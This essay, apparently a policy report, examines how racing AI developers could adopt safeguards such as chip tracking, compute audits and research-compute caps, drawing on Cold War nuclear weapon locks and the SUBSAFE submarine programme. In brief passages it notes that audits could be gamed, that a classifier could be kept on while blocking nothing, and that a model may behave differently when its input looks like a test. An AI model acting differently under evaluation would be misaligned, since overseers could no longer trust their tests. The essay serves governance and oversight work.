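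The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but Nvidia's announcement doesn't include a figure for how much it slows a chip. The location check probably slows chips very little. If every chip stopped work for a full second each hour to answer it, a company would lose 0.03 per cent of its compute and fall less than two hours behind. A scheme that also encrypted every job would use more compute, and if it slowed chips by 5 per cent, the company would fall 13.5 days behind.

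Privacy is the more serious objection. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators asked Nvidia for clarification because they were concerned that location checks could be used for surveillance. Nvidia denied having any hidden access. But the software also reports the inventory and health of a customer's chips, and few companies would want a foreign supplier or government to have that information.

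### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

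By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for that package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Congress had not yet passed it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers supports his account.

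The bill may be too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version requires only "periodic" audits, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips beforehand. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but is right that inspectors need to arrive unannounced.

### Finding out what chips did

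Even an accurate location doesn't show what a chip is doing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. A developer would declare its training runs and keep enough records to repeat any part of them. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and check that each matched a declared run.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If an undeclared run used a share q of all chips, a random sample of n chips would include at least one of them with probability

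1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of chips are of the kind inspectors are looking for, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from, which location checks can help to provide.

Auditing a company's logs would be quicker to arrange because it doesn't depend on new chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. They admit that their basic method could fail against a company determined to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

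### What verification gives its adopter

A company already knows what its own chips are doing, so it learns little from an outside inspection. The inspection reassures its rivals, which helps the company only if they show restraint or accept inspections too. A state gains from verification when it has a rule to enforce, as with American export controls. The Chip Security Act would not reassure China about American AI development, because it covers only chips outside the United States.

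Verification is more valuable once rivals have agreed to hold back. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheat whose progress stays hidden for six months gains a three-month lead. Monthly audits would reduce that lead to about two weeks. Each side could then make a conditional commitment with much less to lose if the other cheated.

Verification takes time to build, which is the best argument for adopting it before there is an agreement. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs audited compute records, even a limit that doesn't mention compute, such as a waiting period, because a company could break it on chips that nobody monitors. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also want an early start. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wrote that the tools must exist "before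 we need them", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

Suppose monitoring equipment takes a year to install. If governments wait for an agreement before they start, they will be unable to check compliance during its first year. Even if the chance of an agreement is only one in ten, building early reduces the expected time without verification by about 36 days. Everyone shares that benefit, but a company that already keeps good logs would give up little to prepare them for auditors. It could build the system alone and promise to publish the results only if its rivals publish theirs.

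### Caps on research compute

The most demanding use of compute monitoring is to enforce a cap on the share of compute that companies devote to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a blog version of this proposal, gives an example of how a company might reallocate its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
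| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. The simple rule gives a similar delay of 12.6 months, because a fall from 64 to 15 per cent takes 2.1 doublings to make up, assuming compute doubles every six months. For a company that starts at 50 per cent, the simple rule gives 10.4 months and Gan's arrival-time formula gives 7.4.

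No company in a close race would adopt such a cap alone. A company with a three-month lead would end up between four and ten months behind. In Gan's model, one company's restraint would also reduce the danger much less than a common rule would. The company could sell the compute it saved, but customers would start to leave as its models fell behind. If every company obeyed the cap, they could all serve more customers without losing their places in the race.

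Even a shared cap would need accurate audits. If the 6 per cent error means six percentage points, a company could use 21 per cent of its compute for research while appearing to use 15. It would gain 2.9 months, about as long as the lead one American company may have over another.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods bring longer-term benefits. Larsen and Dean themselves think that a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

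A country can impose a cap alone more easily than a company can. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies cut the share of their compute used for research from 64 to 15 per cent and Chinese companies kept theirs at 64, the American companies together would still have about twice as much research compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that China would slow down too, because the American models its companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

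But American research compute is divided among several competing companies. If three of them split the total equally and China pooled all of its own, each American company would have about 70 per cent as much as the Chinese project. A year's delay could also use up the whole American lead of 6 to 12 months, unless China slowed down too.

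## Nuclear weapon safety during the Cold War

The estimates so far are based on models and a few years of experience at AI companies. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted about four decades, long enough to show which precautions a country adopts during a race and how quickly. American engineers made nuclear weapons much safer during it, while the government kept building more powerful ones. But some inexpensive safety devices took more than a decade to reach half the arsenal, and American submarine warheads still lack one important precaution.

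### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must explode whenever a proper order arrives and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because every lock or safety switch that prevents an accident is another part that could fail in a war. A safety feature may also add weight, which reduces a missile's range.

In 1968, the Pentagon required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in any accident. In an arsenal of 20,000 weapons, the lifetime limit allows about one chance in 50,000 that any of them would go off in normal conditions. Both limits appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, which also quotes a 1984 Pentagon directive asking for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".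 Under that rule, safety gave way when it conflicted with what the armed services needed a weapon to do.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, some for use on allied aircraft and missiles. On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order, NSAM 160, followed a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) contains both documents.

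Wiesner listed four things a lock might do. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Making a weapon useless to thieves would require a mechanism, still in need of development, that destroyed the weapon when somebody tampered with the lock.

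He then gave Kennedy five options.

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
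| IV | Option III plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last option, which cost eight times as much as the first. Wiesner had called even that cost relatively small and advised him to decide on policy grounds alone.

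Military leaders had long resisted such locks, mainly because a faulty lock or a code that failed to arrive could disable a weapon just when they needed it. They also disliked losing some of their independence. Wiesner replied that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable and that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, the government could give the code to the American officer guarding a weapon, making it as ready for use as one without a lock. This option made the locks easier to accept, but using it would remove their protection in the kind of crisis in which troops were most likely to act without orders.

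PALs also benefited the United States itself. Because Americans held the codes, the United States could spread weapons more widely across Europe without losing control of them, which made a Soviet attack less likely to destroy or capture them all at once. The locks were therefore less of a disadvantage overall than the generals' complaints suggested, and may have been an advantage.

Installing permissive action links (PALs) took much longer than the three months given in one common account, which says the work was finished by September 1962. Wiesner expected a crash programme to take until August 1964, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) was issued in March 1963, six months after the work was supposedly finished. In 1974, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that several kinds of short-range weapons still had no PAL,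 and equipping them took another two years. In 1981, about half the weapons still had only mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for certain bombs. The last of these locks stayed in use until 1987.

The United States took about 14 years to fit the locks and 25 to replace the stopgaps, despite a presidential order, low costs and a working device. Some of the delay was technical. Because adding locks to finished weapons was slow, Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into every future weapon so that the option would always exist. The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that troops might carry close to the front but that was so small it had little room for one.

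### The Minuteman dispute

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for it until they had a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later remembered personally making sure that the missiles got the locks.

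The missiles did get locks, but Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, alleged that Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, set them to eight zeros because it feared delay in a war more than an unauthorised launch. Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. According to Blair, everyone knew the combination, and crews had to check before a launch that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told McNamara this in 2004, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

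The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. According to the one in force in June 1973, the code switches would normally be at 00000000, and its launch checklist contained no step for entering anything else. Crews only had to turn a switch. A March 1978 checklist was the first to include a step for inserting an unlock code.

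The zeros in the 1973 manual are not conclusive on their own, because they describe normal conditions rather than a launch. The command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, is stronger evidence. It describes a project to remove the launch code from the control centres and install panels that needed a code sent with the launch order. The crews must therefore have had the code until then, so the lock did not restrain them as intended, whatever the digits were.

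Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would have to go on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the command needed a technical barrier to make up for it. Blair had campaigned for working codes since leaving the Air Force in 1974, but by his own later account, the command acted when the codes helped it to cut costs.

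An AI developer could similarly undermine its own precautions, for example by keeping a misuse classifier on but setting it to block almost nothing. Outside evaluators therefore need to test whether a control works rather than rely on the company's record of installing it.

The Navy resisted permissive action links (PALs) longer than the Air Force did. In 1990, the Drell panel noted that a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch its missiles but could physically launch them without any outside information. Naval weapons did not all have PALs until 1996 or 1997. The Navy's worry about readiness was more reasonable than the Air Force's, since it is much harder to send a code to a submerged submarine than to a missile silo.

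### Insensitive explosive and the W88

Most nuclear weapons contain a plutonium core inside a shell of chemical explosive, which squeezes the core to start the nuclear reaction. If the explosive goes off by accident, it will probably not cause a nuclear explosion, but it can scatter plutonium over about 100 square kilometres as fine dust that lodges in people's lungs.

Insensitive high explosive greatly reduces this danger. According to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, an impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. But insensitive high explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer must use about 50 percent more of it by weight, which makes the warhead heavier and larger.

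In 1983, the United States chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead for its new submarine missile, the Trident II. The military wanted the missile to carry eight W88s to its maximum range. Insensitive explosive would have meant either modestly less powerful warheads, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Less range would have forced submarines to patrol closer to their targets or to cover fewer of them. With seven warheads per missile, the Navy would have needed about 14 per cent more missiles to keep the same number of warheads at sea.

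The people who made the decision also thought they were giving up very little safety by going without insensitive explosive, since submarine warheads spend most of their lives far from the public. The Navy had by then been certifying its submarines' hulls under strict rules for twenty years, so general indifference to safety does not explain the choice.

By 1990, this judgement looked worse. The Trident II carries its warheads in a ring around its third-stage motor, instead of on top, so that the missile fits into the submarine. The motor's propellant can detonate, so if a crane dropped a missile during loading, the motor might explode and set off the warheads. A propellant that is almost impossible to detonate would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. Engineers had also used faster computers to simulate accidents in three dimensions, and found that some warheads were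 more likely to cause an unintended nuclear explosion than anyone had believed. The public part of the report does not name those warheads.

The Drell panel said that nobody had the data for a credible estimate of the danger, and it asked for a national review rather than a redesign while a factory shutdown had interrupted production of the W88 anyway. It also described two ways to reduce the danger without reducing the missile's range. The Navy could load the missile before attaching the warheads, which would remove the danger of a loading accident. Alternatively, if an arms control treaty reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a Trident II with insensitive explosive and safer propellant could fly even farther than the existing one. Conventional explosive was worth its danger only because each side wanted as many warheads as possible, so an agreement between the rivals could remove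 both the disadvantage of the safer design and the pressure to reject it.

The arms race ended soon afterwards, but the W88 kept its conventional explosive. A refurbishment began in 2012, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead. Engineers replaced the parts that arm and fire the weapon and added protection against lightning. In 2014, the council that oversees American warheads widened the work to include the explosive, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains them. The engineers installed fresh conventional explosive. They completed the last warhead in November 2025, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *As W88 production ends, Sandia looks to next phase*. Jacobson (2015), in *As NNSA Steadies LEP Workload, FPU on Navy Portion of Interoperable Warhead*, reported that the added work on the explosive pushed the Navy's part of a planned shared warhead,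 a possible successor to the W88, back to 2035.

According to Physics Today's *Take your pick a new warhead or a new program of record*, most other American weapons now have the safer explosive, and the Navy's planned W93 probably will too. The land-based W87-1 will also use it. The Department of Energy's *W87-1 Modification Program* (2019) explains that this warhead is based on a previously tested nuclear component, so it needs no new underground test. The need for new tests was a serious obstacle for other designs, because the United States stopped underground testing in 1992.

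A choice made in 1983 to avoid losing about a tenth of a missile's range is therefore still in effect more than thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI developer can usually switch on a filter later, but the layout of a data centre or the security features of its chips can be as hard to change as a warhead's design.

Insensitive explosive could also help the country that adopted it produce weapons faster. Workers have to assemble weapons with conventional explosive one at a time, but they can build several with insensitive explosive in the same area at once. Air Force Magazine reports an NNSA estimate that this could double production. But the Department of Energy owns the factories, while the loss of range affected the Navy, so faster production did little to persuade the Navy. An AI company can have the same problem if a precaution helps one team but delays another.

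### Electrical safety devices

The Drell panel's other main subject was a device with almost no military drawback. Engineers at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, developed the enhanced nuclear detonation safety system in 1972 to keep stray electricity from arming a weapon in a crash or fire. It encloses the vital electrical parts behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closes only when it receives a specific code from an operator, and the other only when the weapon goes through the motion of a real flight. Each keeps out stray electricity in all but about one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both do is

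1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the Pentagon's limit for an accident. There is also a weak link, a part without which the weapon cannot explode. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the switches.

The panel called the electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive. It entered the arsenal in 1977 and was in 52 per cent of weapons by the start of 1990, an increase of about four percentage points a year. Insensitive explosive arrived in 1979 and had reached 25 per cent by the same date, a little over two points a year. The electrical system took almost nothing from a weapon's performance, which evidently helped it spread, but nearly half the arsenal still lacked it after 13 years.

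Safety improvements were delayed mainly because the government put its money into new weapons before it repaired old ones. In 1985, a presidential task group found that officials had known since 1973 of ways to make the stockpile safer but had not begun to modify weapons until 1984, which it called "distressing". From 1974 on, for example, people repeatedly warned that a fire on a bomber waiting on the runway could scatter plutonium from the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile the bombers carried, or even cause a nuclear explosion. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the defence secretary removed it after the danger became public.

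Weapon safety reviewers were also poorly placed to press objections, because the service that used a weapon always chaired its review groups, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The panel wanted independent teams to challenge each design and take disagreements directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It wrote that a dispute should require proof that the weapon was safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. Embedded evaluators at an AI company would need much the same powers.

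Changing how the armed services handled weapons sometimes improved safety faster than changing the weapons themselves. In 1968, Strategic Air Command stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and the Drell panel found no accident after that year in which an American weapon scattered plutonium. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles by then, so it probably gave up less by ending these flights than it would have a few years earlier. Retiring old weapons also helped. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the mid-1990s by a campaign group called the Los Alamos Study Group, argued that retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns.

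### Sharing safety with rivals

An accidental or unauthorised launch by either side could have started a war that destroyed both, so the United States had reason to want Soviet weapons to be safe too. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines four cases in which the United States had to decide whether to share its nuclear safety methods with another country. It shared basic methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, when the rivalry was at its most dangerous. It later withheld more complex methods from China and Pakistan, but shared them with Russia between 1994 and 2007.

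Ding argues that how easily countries can share a safety technology depends on the technology. A simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a warhead, is easy to pass on because a competent country can then design its own version. Modern devices sit deep inside the warhead, and much of the knowledge needed to build them is hard to write down. Engineers have to work together closely to transfer that knowledge, and they need enough trust to do so without revealing or demanding secrets about the weapons themselves.

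When China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American warheads. American officials saw legal obstacles to sharing PALs with Pakistan, and the Pakistanis feared that American PALs might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. From 2001 the United States instead gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to guard its weapons. Years of contact between American and Russian laboratories made closer cooperation with Russia possible.

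Four cases are too few to show that trust between engineers was decisive. Russia in the 1990s was also short of money and on fairly good terms with the United States, which might have been enough even without that trust. But engineers did find ways around secrecy when governments wanted them to. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their own work on PALs to American colleagues, who told them only when they were on the wrong track. This gave the French useful help without requiring the Americans to hand over a design.

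RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer for its own protection, but warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. It may therefore be safer to discuss procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. This is a sensible start, but if complex methods need trust between engineers, diplomats who avoid technical subjects may not have that trust when they need it. RAND notes that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation on PALs possible.

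AI developers take the least risk when they share safety methods that don't improve the underlying model, such as Anthropic's published design for cheaper misuse classifiers.

### How far the comparison holds

The American record fits the idea that competitors in a race will spend money on safety more readily than they will give up performance. Kennedy readily approved $23.4 million for locks, while the Navy refused to give up one warhead in eight. An AI company would probably also pay for classifiers and logs long before it gave up a model design that its rivals were using. But a low price was not enough to get a precaution adopted quickly. The locks in Europe had a president's support, and the SRAM-A came off alert only after public attention. Where civilian leaders did not check that a precaution worked, as with the Minuteman locks, it could go unused for years.

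Kennedy could give orders to his generals, but no one has comparable authority over the competing AI companies. A government could impose a precaution on all the companies in its own country, but only a company's board can impose one on that company alone, and the board shares the company's interest in winning. The armed services also did not have to earn the money for their precautions. This difference matters less for the richest AI companies, which lack time more than money.

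The Cold War was an easier test in another respect. Once each side could destroy the other, a new missile that arrived six months late or flew 4 per cent less far made no decisive difference. An AI developer may believe that a lead of a few months will decide the race, and will then resist delays more strongly than the Pentagon did. The Cold War also had only two main racers, and in Gan's model a single rival is more likely than several to reciprocate restraint.

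AI developers can spread a new safety measure faster than nuclear weapon designers could. A warhead stays in service for decades, so a precaution built only into new warheads spreads slowly through the stockpile. Leading AI companies replace their models within months, so a safety method built into the next model can soon protect most of their customers.

Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from this history. The Drell panel put its findings on individual weapons in a classified section, and the Minuteman dispute is still unresolved after half a century because the Air Force has not released all its records. No American weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear yield, including the thousands that lacked modern safety devices for years, so nobody can say which precautions prevented a catastrophe. The panel warned against treating a "lucky" system as a safe one.

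## Submarine safety after the loss of the Thresher

The US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, in 1963, only after the Thresher, a new submarine, sank with everyone aboard. The programme lengthened refits and kept submarines out of service during the Cold War, and it is still in force. It was a far greater burden than giving up one warhead in eight for a safer explosive, which the Navy later refused to do.

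### A boat that sailed too soon

USS Thresher joined the fleet in 1961 as the first of a new class of nuclear-powered submarines built to hunt Soviet ones. Its test depth, the greatest depth at which it could operate, was 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for earlier post-war designs, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. On 10 April 1963, it sank during a deep test dive about 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard.

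Thresher had just left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard after a refit. Yurso (2017), in *Unraveling the Thresher's Story*, recalls that the work was planned for six months and 35,000 days of labour but took nine months and more than 100,000 days. The yard was also building missile submarines, which had top priority and usually got workers and materials first. To finish Thresher, the yard stopped looking for damage from earlier explosive tests and stopped inspecting pipe joints.

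About 3,000 of those joints, sealed with a silver alloy, had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. Inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, on condition that the tests did not delay the boat. They found 14 per cent below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard, according to Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. To test more, workers would have had to strip insulation from the pipes, which would have delayed the boat and raised the bill. The yard's report on the refit reached headquarters only after the sinking, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*

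The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down automatically, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Air cools as it expands, so moisture in it froze on strainers inside the pipes and blocked the flow. The strainers were not part of the boat's design, and nobody had fully tested the system. When the court tested it on a sister boat at the dockside, ice formed within 30 seconds.

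Some experts doubt that a burst pipe came first. *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, an analysis of underwater recordings, puts an electrical failure first. But the ballast system fails in both accounts. *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987) argues that the uncertainty led to wider reforms, because the navy could not blame a single part and so had to review how it designed, built, operated and repaired all its submarines. In 1964, an admiral told Congress that "we moved too fast and too far" in improving submarines' fighting abilities, and that safety had not kept pace.

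### How certification works

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December. Certification has five main steps:

1. Engineers draw a boundary around everything that keeps the sea out or brings the boat back up after flooding.
2. Builders keep evidence of the design, materials, workmanship and tests for everything inside the boundary. Workers sign for what they did, and the records can go back to the quarry that a metal came from, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023).
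3. Auditors check a sample of the work against the records. Separate audits examine the shipyards, the engineering offices and headquarters.
4. The manager responsible for the boat presents the evidence to a senior official, who certifies it for sea trials. After the trials, a second review decides whether it may operate without restrictions.
5. Anyone who later opens a system inside the boundary has to record the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at set intervals.

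The programme certifies work only on evidence that somebody else can verify. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, explains that even good work is not certified without such evidence, and that the programme does not accept estimates of the probability of failure. This standard suits pipes better than AI models, because a pipe joint is the same during an inspection as at sea, while a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

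The Navy let uncertified submarines already in service keep sailing under depth limits until a shipyard could refit them.

### What the programme cost

The depth limits took effect at once and reduced one of the main advantages of the newest boats. The refits then took submarines out of normal operations. Callaghan describes more than a hundred tasks, including X-ray and ultrasonic inspection, new emergency ballast systems, and valves that one person could close from a central position. The stricter standards also made some critical parts, such as seawater piping, hard to obtain.

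The best estimate of the cost comes from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. He told Congress that building submarines to the proper standard would add only about 2 per cent to the price of each. At that price, 50 boats built to the standard cost as much as 51 ordinary ones, so the standard pays for itself if it saves one boat in 50, even without counting the lives of the crew. However, Rickover was arguing for stricter standards, and his figure excludes the cost of refitting existing boats.

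Refits probably reduced the fleet's strength much more. Bowdoin College's *The USS Scorpion* says that the new safety rules lengthened a major overhaul from nine months to 36. The figure comes from a history course, not the Navy, so it may be too high. If it is right, a boat with a service life of 25 years lost 27 extra months, or 9 per cent of that life, to a single refit. For a fleet, that is like doing without one boat in 11. Far fewer boats than that were sinking, so on these figures the Navy gave up more time at sea than it could expect to save by preventing losses. It must have put a high value on the crews and on their confidence in the boats.

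The Navy later recovered some of this time. In 1969 it wanted to keep USS Queenfish at sea for an extra year before its overhaul, so it inspected the boat's critical parts. Lloyd (2006) calls the results "surprisingly poor" in *SUBSAFE*. In response, the Navy added the regular inspections in step five, which are now the technical basis for letting boats keep diving to their full test depth.

### The record before and after

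The Navy usually summarises SUBSAFE's record by comparing submarine losses outside combat before and after 1963. It lost 16 submarines from 1915 to 1963, one every three years, and has since lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had no SUBSAFE certificate. But many of the earlier boats sank in ways that the programme doesn't address. The table takes the 16 boats from Lloyd and sorts them by the causes given in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018).

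| How the boat sank | 1915 to 1945 | 1946 to 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or grounding | F-1, H-1, O-5, S-51, S-4, S-26, R-19 | Stickleback |
| Flooding, or sinking on a deep test dive | F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9 | Thresher |
| Battery explosion | None | Cochino |
| Unknown | R-12, S-28 | None |

Half of the 16 boats collided with something or ran aground. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2023. It lost one, so submarines did become safer, but SUBSAFE isn't the reason collisions and battery explosions stopped sinking them.

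Thresher is the only post-war loss of the kind that the programme was meant to prevent. One such loss in the 17.6 years between the war and SUBSAFE would imply about 3.4 in the next 60. The chance of having none by luck would then be

e^(−3.4) = 3.3%.

Even this overstates the evidence. The Navy started the programme because Thresher sank, so the period before it was bound to end with a loss, which inflates the earlier rate. The count also depends on definitions. The 16 losses include Squalus, although the Navy raised it and sent it back to sea. The later losses exclude USS Guitarro, which sank at its pier in 1969 while under construction, although the sinking delayed its completion by almost three years.

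More direct evidence comes from 2005, when USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. The collision killed one crew member and wrecked the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked, and the boat returned to port under its own power. Thresher's ballast system had failed in 1963 in an emergency that began with much less damage.

### Scorpion's postponed safety work

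Scorpion sank in the Atlantic on 22 May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had been due for SUBSAFE work during an overhaul at Norfolk the year before. Leveson writes that the Navy was trying to shorten overhauls under Cold War pressure, and that its most senior officer approved a reduced overhaul. Scorpion did not get the required inspections, the new emergency ballast system or the central valve controls. EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)* also says the Navy cut the work drastically to get the boat back to sea sooner. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, the overhaul began in February 1967, and the boat was training at sea by October.

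The Navy therefore traded safety for time at sea four years after making the rules. But the missing work may not have contributed to the sinking of Scorpion. The court of inquiry reached no firm conclusion, though it listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes. Cox puts the likelihood of a Soviet attack at about zero. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The case is therefore good evidence that a navy in a race will grant exceptions to its own rules, though poor evidence that the programme saves boats. According to Leveson, the Navy reaffirmed after the loss that it needed SUBSAFE.

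### Soviet submarines under the same rivalry

Soviet submarines were less safe because the country was trying to catch up. Historian Taylor Downing says the Soviet Union built K-19, an early nuclear submarine, too hastily because it wanted to match the United States (InsideHook, *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*). In 1961, K-19's reactor lost its cooling. The boat had no backup system, so crew members improvised one and died as a result (19FortyFive).

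K-219 sank in 1986 after an accident in one of its missile tubes. The Soviet navy had been lengthening deployments, which left less time for maintenance and training, according to SlashGear's *This Soviet Submarine Narrowly Avoided Nuclear Disaster*. A veteran Soviet submarine commander blamed the period's accidents on faulty construction, poor rescue equipment and the navy's slowness to accept new ideas. Komsomolets, a deep-diving prototype that the navy sent on operational patrols, sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989 (Montgomery, *The Komsomolets Disaster*, 1995). A fire caused the sinking. In *The Loss of the Soviet Submarine 'Komsomolets'*, Bystrov, a Soviet naval editor, found weaknesses in design, construction and management behind the disaster.

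According to TIME's *Lessons From Tragedy*, the 228 Americans who died on Thresher and Scorpion were fewer than half the number of Russian dead, even without counting the crew of the Kursk, which sank in 2000.

This contrast is strong evidence that haste is dangerous, but weaker evidence about SUBSAFE. The programme does not cover reactors, missiles or fires, and K-19's accident happened before it existed. The Americans avoided reactor disasters mainly through Rickover's separate and stricter rules for nuclear equipment. The two countries also differed in wealth and in how openly they could discuss mistakes. The Americans hurried too. In 1964, a Soviet naval officer accused them of testing Thresher with "criminal haste", and Yurso's account largely supports him.

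### Why the programme lasted

When a submarine sinks, the Navy loses its own people. Designers and senior managers routinely join sea trials, so those who approve a boat may be aboard when it first dives. Every year, people who work on SUBSAFE at headquarters watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. An AI company has less of this personal incentive to be careful, because much of the harm from a misused or stolen model would fall on people outside the company.

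Safety work helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union by preventing the loss of submarines, even though it kept them in the shipyard for longer. Thresher was the most advanced American weapon against Soviet submarines, and it sank as the Soviet fleet was expanding. The Navy kept the safety programme as its position worsened. A congressional hearing held between 1969 and 1971 covered the loss of the American lead in the number of nuclear submarines.

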